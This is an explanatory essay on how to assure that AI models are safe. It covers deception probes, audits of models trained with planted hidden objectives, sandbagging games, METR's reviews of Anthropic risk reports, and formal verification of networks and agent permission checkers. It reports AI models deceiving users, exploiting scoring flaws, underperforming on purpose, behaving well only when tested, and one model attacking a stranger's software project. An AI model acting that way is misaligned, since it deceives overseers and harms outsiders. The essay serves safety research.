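An evaluator with access to a model's internal activity can examine that activity instead of relying on the model's answers. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed factor and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers adjust the factors using labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, until the scores separate the two groups.

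Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research (2025) trained such probes on simple examples of honesty and deception. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases in which Meta's Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, deceived people, for example by concealing insider trading. The probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one between 96 and 99.9 per cent of the time. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers.

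The probe's 1 per cent false-alarm rate is high when deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would catch at least 95 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. The researchers did not consider the probe good enough to be a robust defence. They also knew which answers were deceptive because they had arranged the situations, but there are no labelled examples of an objective that nobody has discovered.

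Auditing exercises avoid this problem by planting the objective first. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used during training. For instance, the model had learnt that the scorers liked chocolate in recipes, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Seth and Sankarapu cite this as support for looking inside models. The result supports giving auditors more access, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the exercise can't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

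A larger exercise suggests the opposite. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models with planted behaviours of 14 kinds. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal these behaviours. An AI investigator did best with tools for questioning the model from outside, and tools that read the model's internal activity helped only sometimes. The auditors in both exercises knew that there was something to find. An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model can't tell whether it has no hidden behaviour or the search was too weak.

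Claims that a model lacks an ability raise a similar problem, because the model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes a game the institute organised to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions, and the other team could not reliably tell which. A little training on the task did bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging.

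Full access to the weights has not made models easy to explain. Seth and Sankarapu say that Google DeepMind shifted in 2025 from trying to reverse-engineer models to more modest, practical methods. Researchers there and elsewhere have reported that sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features, do worse than linear probes on practical tasks. Seth and Sankarapu treat Anthropic as the counterexample, and cite its auditing exercises as evidence that narrow checks for hidden objectives are becoming feasible. Probes alone can't provide such checks, because they need labelled examples of what they are meant to find.

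### A pilot, and the objections to it

Seth and Sankarapu know that these methods are immature, and propose a voluntary trial rather than a legal duty. A developer would make a testable claim, for example that its model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with making biological weapons. It would support the claim with three measurements:

- a probe that recognises such requests from the model's internal activity and ranks at least 95 per cent of pairs correctly
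- an experiment that disables the parts of the model thought to be responsible and lowers refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations
- a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training and not before

An outside verifier would set minimum thresholds beforehand, repeat the measurements in a secure enclave on a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome whether or not it favoured the developer. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller versions of the second experiment are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not feasible for the largest models. The enclave would need guarding, since researchers have used cheap equipment to forge reports from such hardware.

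The rules for publishing and for setting thresholds are good, but the pilot is limited to claims that a verifier can test on a set of examples. One such claim is that a model refuses requests about weapons, for which ordinary tests already give decent evidence. The claim that a model has no hidden objective can't be tested this way, so even a successful pilot would leave open the question that motivated it.

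Seth and Sankarapu reply to the objection that interpretability is too immature by saying that this is why the trial should be voluntary, and that narrow measurements already work when developers cooperate. They take more seriously the worry that regulators would replace one kind of weak evidence with another that only looks more scientific. They would therefore require three separate measurements to agree and, if the pilot fails, have governments ask developers for more modest claims. But the measurements may not be very independent, because all three could pick up the same misleading feature, much as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Another objection is that evaluators simply need more access. Seth and Sankarapu respond that access alone does not help anyone who can't interpret what they see, which DeepMind's experience seems to support.

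### What METR could confirm about Anthropic's risk report

Most regulators and buyers will never examine a model's internal activity, so they have to rely on someone who reviews the developer's evidence. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published assessments of the risk from its models' misalignment, with reviews by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is in effect an assurance case, arguing through eight numbered claims that the risk of catastrophe is low. One is an absence claim, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each of the four supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together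 they can justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. A model good at recognising tests could undermine at least two of them, because the company's experience with earlier models also comes partly from tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a METR review based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

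The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

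So Jurkovic and colleagues could check whether the argument supported its conclusion, and could warn the public that the unpublished evidence was less reassuring than the published evidence. They could not tell from the report alone whether the experiments had gone as Anthropic described, or what the company had left out. Their review was still far better than the one the Nimrod's safety case received from an adviser that had not read the reports.

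More access led to a more specific disagreement in a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic could again remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was removed.

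Developers have begun to offer outsiders more access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes "embedded evaluators", who would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's first is the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic will pay. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Makers of security products also pay the laboratories that certify them, but a public body reviews those laboratories' work. Leaders of the major AI companies have signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent auditors, but participation is voluntary and the companies still largely decide what outsiders see.

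### Where tests and an assurance case are enough

METR's reviewers found the limits of the models' abilities the most convincing reason to think risk was low, and tests are the usual way to establish those limits. This supports the view that good tests, combined in an assurance case, are enough for regulators to act on, as they are for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu agree for many claims. Singapore's scheme earned its green rating because it covers properties such as bias and robustness, for which third parties can rerun the tests. But Seth and Sankarapu reject the comparison with aircraft and medical devices for claims about hidden objectives, arguing that physics limits how those products can fail. This argument is weak for aircraft software, because testing can't demonstrate its required reliability either, and regulators still approve the software. A better argument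 is that a model with a hidden objective might behave well only when it is being inspected, which flight software has no tendency to do.

A test still has to measure the right thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports an example from the company's advice to other developers. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it would not help anyone who needed it.

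UK AISI has published a template for an "inability" argument, which aims to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The developer identifies tasks that a serious cyberattack would require, then shows that the model fails at them even with good tools and many attempts. Tests can therefore address the claim that the ability is absent, provided the model is trying to succeed. The argument also stops holding as models improve. By spring 2026, two models, including GPT-5.5, had completed one of UK AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

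Developers can also limit the damage a model could do, whatever its objectives. Researchers who work on "AI control" raise this last objection, and Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits risk only while the precautions work and reveals nothing about the model itself. They are right, but a benefits office may not need to know more about the model. It could let the model recommend exemptions, have an ordinary program enforce the cap for everyone else, and have a clerk decide each recommended exemption and a random sample of the refusals. The office would then have to show that these precautions work, which is a claim about software and staff.

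Järviniemi and colleagues consider it essential that a test environment prevents harm even if the model attempts it. In the July accident, a sealed network would have protected the maintainer without anyone having to work out why Mythos 5 attacked. But this safeguard easily fails in practice. In four separate incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the network and it was connected.

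## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

An unsafe model can pass every test if it recognises that it is being tested, and a sealed network protects outsiders only if it is configured correctly. Some researchers therefore want developers of powerful AI to prove mathematically that their systems cannot cause certain harms.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue for proving AI systems safe because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They add that checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was hard. They want graphics processors to run only programs that carry a proof of compliance with agreed rules, and DNA synthesis machines to accept only orders that carry a proof of safety. People would write the rules with AI's help, and AI would write the programs and the proofs.

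Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to discover useful methods that other tools would turn into ordinary code with a proof, because they thought the inner workings of neural networks were "far too messy" for formal verification. Companies have instead kept deploying the networks themselves. The forecast about proofs has held up better, since AI now writes very long ones. Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote that even the most powerful AI could not fake safety by proving something false. That is true in logic, but a flawed proof checker can accept a false proof, as the flaws that Lean's developers repaired in July 2026 showed.

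### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned the idea into a general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that failure is impossible or an upper limit on its probability.

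For a benefits office, the specification could be that no household receives more than the cap in a month. The world model would include the clerk who types in the cap and the household that files two claims. The verifier would have to cover the money people receive, whereas the proof of the benefit-cap program covers only the number the program reports. In effect, the whole argument from code to requirement would have to be mathematical.

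Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part. Ordinary testing is near the bottom of their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the method also gives a limit on how much it has left unchecked. The highest-ranked specification would encode everything people might want in every context, and nobody has come close to writing one.

A guarantee is only as good as its world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the loss. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability of at least

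(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε, the chance of an error at each step, is one in 1,000, a ten-step plan keeps a 99 per cent guarantee, but a 1,000-step plan keeps only 37 per cent. Raising the longer plan's guarantee to 99.9 per cent requires an ε of about one in a million. That figure has to come from observation, which by the rule of three takes about 3 million steps without an error. The proof therefore still depends on observational evidence, which it was meant to improve on.

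### Proofs about neural networks

The property of neural networks that researchers have worked on most is robustness, which means that no small change to an input alters the output. Robustness matters because small changes can fool a network. Wing, in *Trustworthy AI*, mentions graffiti that makes an image classifier misread a stop sign. For an image x₀ that the network puts in class c, robustness requires the following of every image x and every other class j:

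if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then score_c(x) > score_j(x).

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numerical values. If each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are about 10^1465 versions of the image, which is too many to test.

To see how a proof covers them, suppose a tiny network reads scanned letters for the benefits office, and a positive score y means that the letter asks for an exemption. Let x be the change in one pixel's brightness, anywhere from −1 to 1. The network calculates

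a = max(0, x + 1), b = max(0, x), y = 0.5 + a − b

The verifier first finds the range of each number. Here a lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and 1, so y is at least 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. That limit is too low to prove that the answer stays the same. It combines a = 0 with b = 1, which cannot happen together, because a is 0 only when x is −1 and b is 1 only when x is 1. The verifier therefore splits the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, b is 0 and y is at least 0.5. If x is between 0 and 1, a is at least 1 and b at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. The two cases cover every possible change, so no change alters the answer.

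Real networks contain thousands or millions of these "max" operations, and n of them can require up to 2ⁿ cases. The best tools split the problem into fewer cases by recording how each number depends on the input, which gives tighter ranges.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report progress in verifying neural networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It settled all 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a set of small five-input networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Some of those problems once took days, but the 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes for each.

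The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 of its properties, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify. One test used two small transformers, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers had removed the easiest properties, and the winner proved 123 of the 200 in the test. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 401 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as the largest network in the competition and more than five million times as many as either transformer in that test.

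Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One network in the competition, trained so that tools could prove its robustness, correctly classified 57 per cent of a standard set of small images. For 35 per cent of the images, the winning tool could prove that the classification was correct and would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of these images correctly but usually have almost no provable robustness to changes of that size.

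The verifiers themselves have to be trusted, and eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the judges counted as incorrect. The tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties in the test with the two small transformers. But the test's designers had already removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so a false "proved" would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to make tools output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does. Two researchers had the AI tool Claude Code write a verifier over two months, and it came second with no incorrect answers.

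A robust network can still be wrong, because one that misreads a letter and keeps misreading it after every small change satisfies the definition. The proof also covers only images close to the ones the tester chose, whereas people build these networks to handle images nobody has seen yet. Wing therefore wants verifiers to state their assumptions about unseen data, and warns that verification will be "limited to what can be formalized".

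Language makes this harder, because it is unclear what counts as a small change to a sentence. One test in the competition used networks of about 4,000 parameters that judge, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers drew a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence and asked whether the small network gave the same answer everywhere in the box. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs do not cover the larger model.

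### Harm, physics and people

Even a perfect verifier needs a specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could specify something easier to measure instead, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy that measure and still do damage.

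Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can specify safety for a whole system even when they cannot specify its parts. Nobody can define exactly what a self-driving car's camera should recognise as a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should aim for. That is fair, but developers who train a model on a rough aim and then test it do not claim that the result is guaranteed to be safe.

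A second group of objections concerns the physical world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that the relevance of a safety proof might "go out the window" when physicists next revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate. They see more difficulty in ordinary facts that the laws of physics alone do not reveal, such as whether a molecule is toxic to humans.

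Proponents would deal with uncertain facts by making the world model deliberately cautious, as Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature, and a proof can rely on that limit. However, the more possibilities a model allows, the less anyone can prove from it.

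Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models. This does not follow, because a planner needs only one route that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every route. Their better argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit so that others can challenge them, though a good assurance case does this too.

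People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a description of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This works well for a claim such as the benefit cap, which a program can enforce whatever the household does, but badly when the danger is what an AI might persuade someone to do. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology for this purpose. If the model allows people to believe anything they are told, no conversation can be proved safe, and if it rules out some reactions, somebody has to justify leaving them out.

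Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, called the programme "vaporware" in the same discussion. He complained that its advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. The competition results partly support him, because even the largest network there had a narrow task, and the properties proved about it were precise statements about changes to pixels. He also thought that monitoring a system in use would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This seems wrong, since a monitor can check whether the proof's assumptions still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a self-driving car detect conditions outside its world model and then hand over to a simpler backup system.

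### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest public test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 paper. ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

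In November 2025 ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it was cancelling the part of the programme that was to train specialised AI models and moving the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that the programme changed because general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

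The programme now runs to the end of 2027, with cybersecurity as its first application. It will probably end without the demonstration that was meant to persuade governments. In the discussion of her earlier post, critics had said that better software security was useful but not really a plan for AI safety. Others replied that a developer cannot control a stolen model.

Ammann expects the trusted base to shrink towards specifications and assumptions as AI takes over writing proofs. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people write and question specifications, and research on how people affected by a system should have a say in its rules.

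The plan still includes systems with learned parts. A technique that Ammann calls a neural certificate can help show that a neural network keeps a machine such as a drone stable. Engineers train a second network to give each state of the drone a number that is zero when the drone is steady and positive otherwise. If a verifier can prove that the number always falls as the drone moves, the drone must settle. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check. The winner of the 2026 competition solved all 80 problems of this kind. However, those problems used another small neural network to approximate the equations of flight, so the proofs apply only to that approximation.

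### Proving the software around the model

Proving the ordinary software that decides what a model may do is easier than proving the model itself. Omohundro defended this approach in a comment on Ammann's post. The AI can run any calculation, but a gatekeeper must check each solution before it can affect the world. For machines that make DNA, he suggested a list of permitted sequences approved by a biosafety board, and denied that he had wanted software to judge which sequences are safe. The 2023 paper had gone further, proposing design software that would produce only what was "provably safe for humans". With a list, biologists judge what is safe, and the proof shows only that the machine makes only sequences on the list.

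The same approach suits AI agents, which are models that act by calling other programs. Amazon, which proved its cloud permissions engine correct in 2024, also has Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. Amazon's engineers proved in Lean that, for example, a Cedar rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. Customers run a version written in Rust, which the engineers compare with the Lean version on millions of random inputs. In December 2025 Amazon announced a service that checks AI agents' actions against Cedar rules before they take effect.

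Suppose the benefits office lets an agent read letters and request payments. A small checking program records how much it has paid each household this month. It approves a payment of a cents to household h only if

paid(h) + a ≤ cap, or a clerk has approved an exemption for h

It then adds a to paid(h) and releases the money. Every total is zero at the start of the month, and no approved payment can raise the total above the cap for a household without an exemption. The proof takes a few lines and also covers a household that splits its rent across two claims, a case the original specification missed. Most importantly, the proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if the model has a hidden objective, recognises when it is being tested or obeys instructions hidden in a letter.

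The proof assumes that the agent has no other way to make payments and cannot change the cap or the totals. A formally verified kernel such as seL4 can keep the agent's software out of the checker's memory. The checker must also finish one request before starting the next. Otherwise, it may compare two requests with the same old total and approve both, exceeding the cap.

Within those limits, the agent can still do a lot of harm. It could refuse every claim, since paying nothing never breaks the cap. It could misread a letter and deny a family an exemption, or write a false summary that persuades a clerk to approve one. The office could add rules against some of these, such as allowing only clerks to refuse claims, but each rule covers only the harms its author thought of.

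Rules can also be wrong. A firewall proven to follow its rules perfectly would still have enforced the mistaken network settings behind the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

Permission checks are weakest when the harm lies in the content of an action. A rule can limit whom an agent writes to, but no one can yet define honesty precisely enough to prove that an agent sends only honest messages. A rule against all contact with outsiders would have stopped Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project, and would have suited a test on a simulated network. But an agent whose job is to contribute to other people's software needs permission to submit code and write messages, and a permission check that allows this cannot distinguish helpful contributions from malicious ones.
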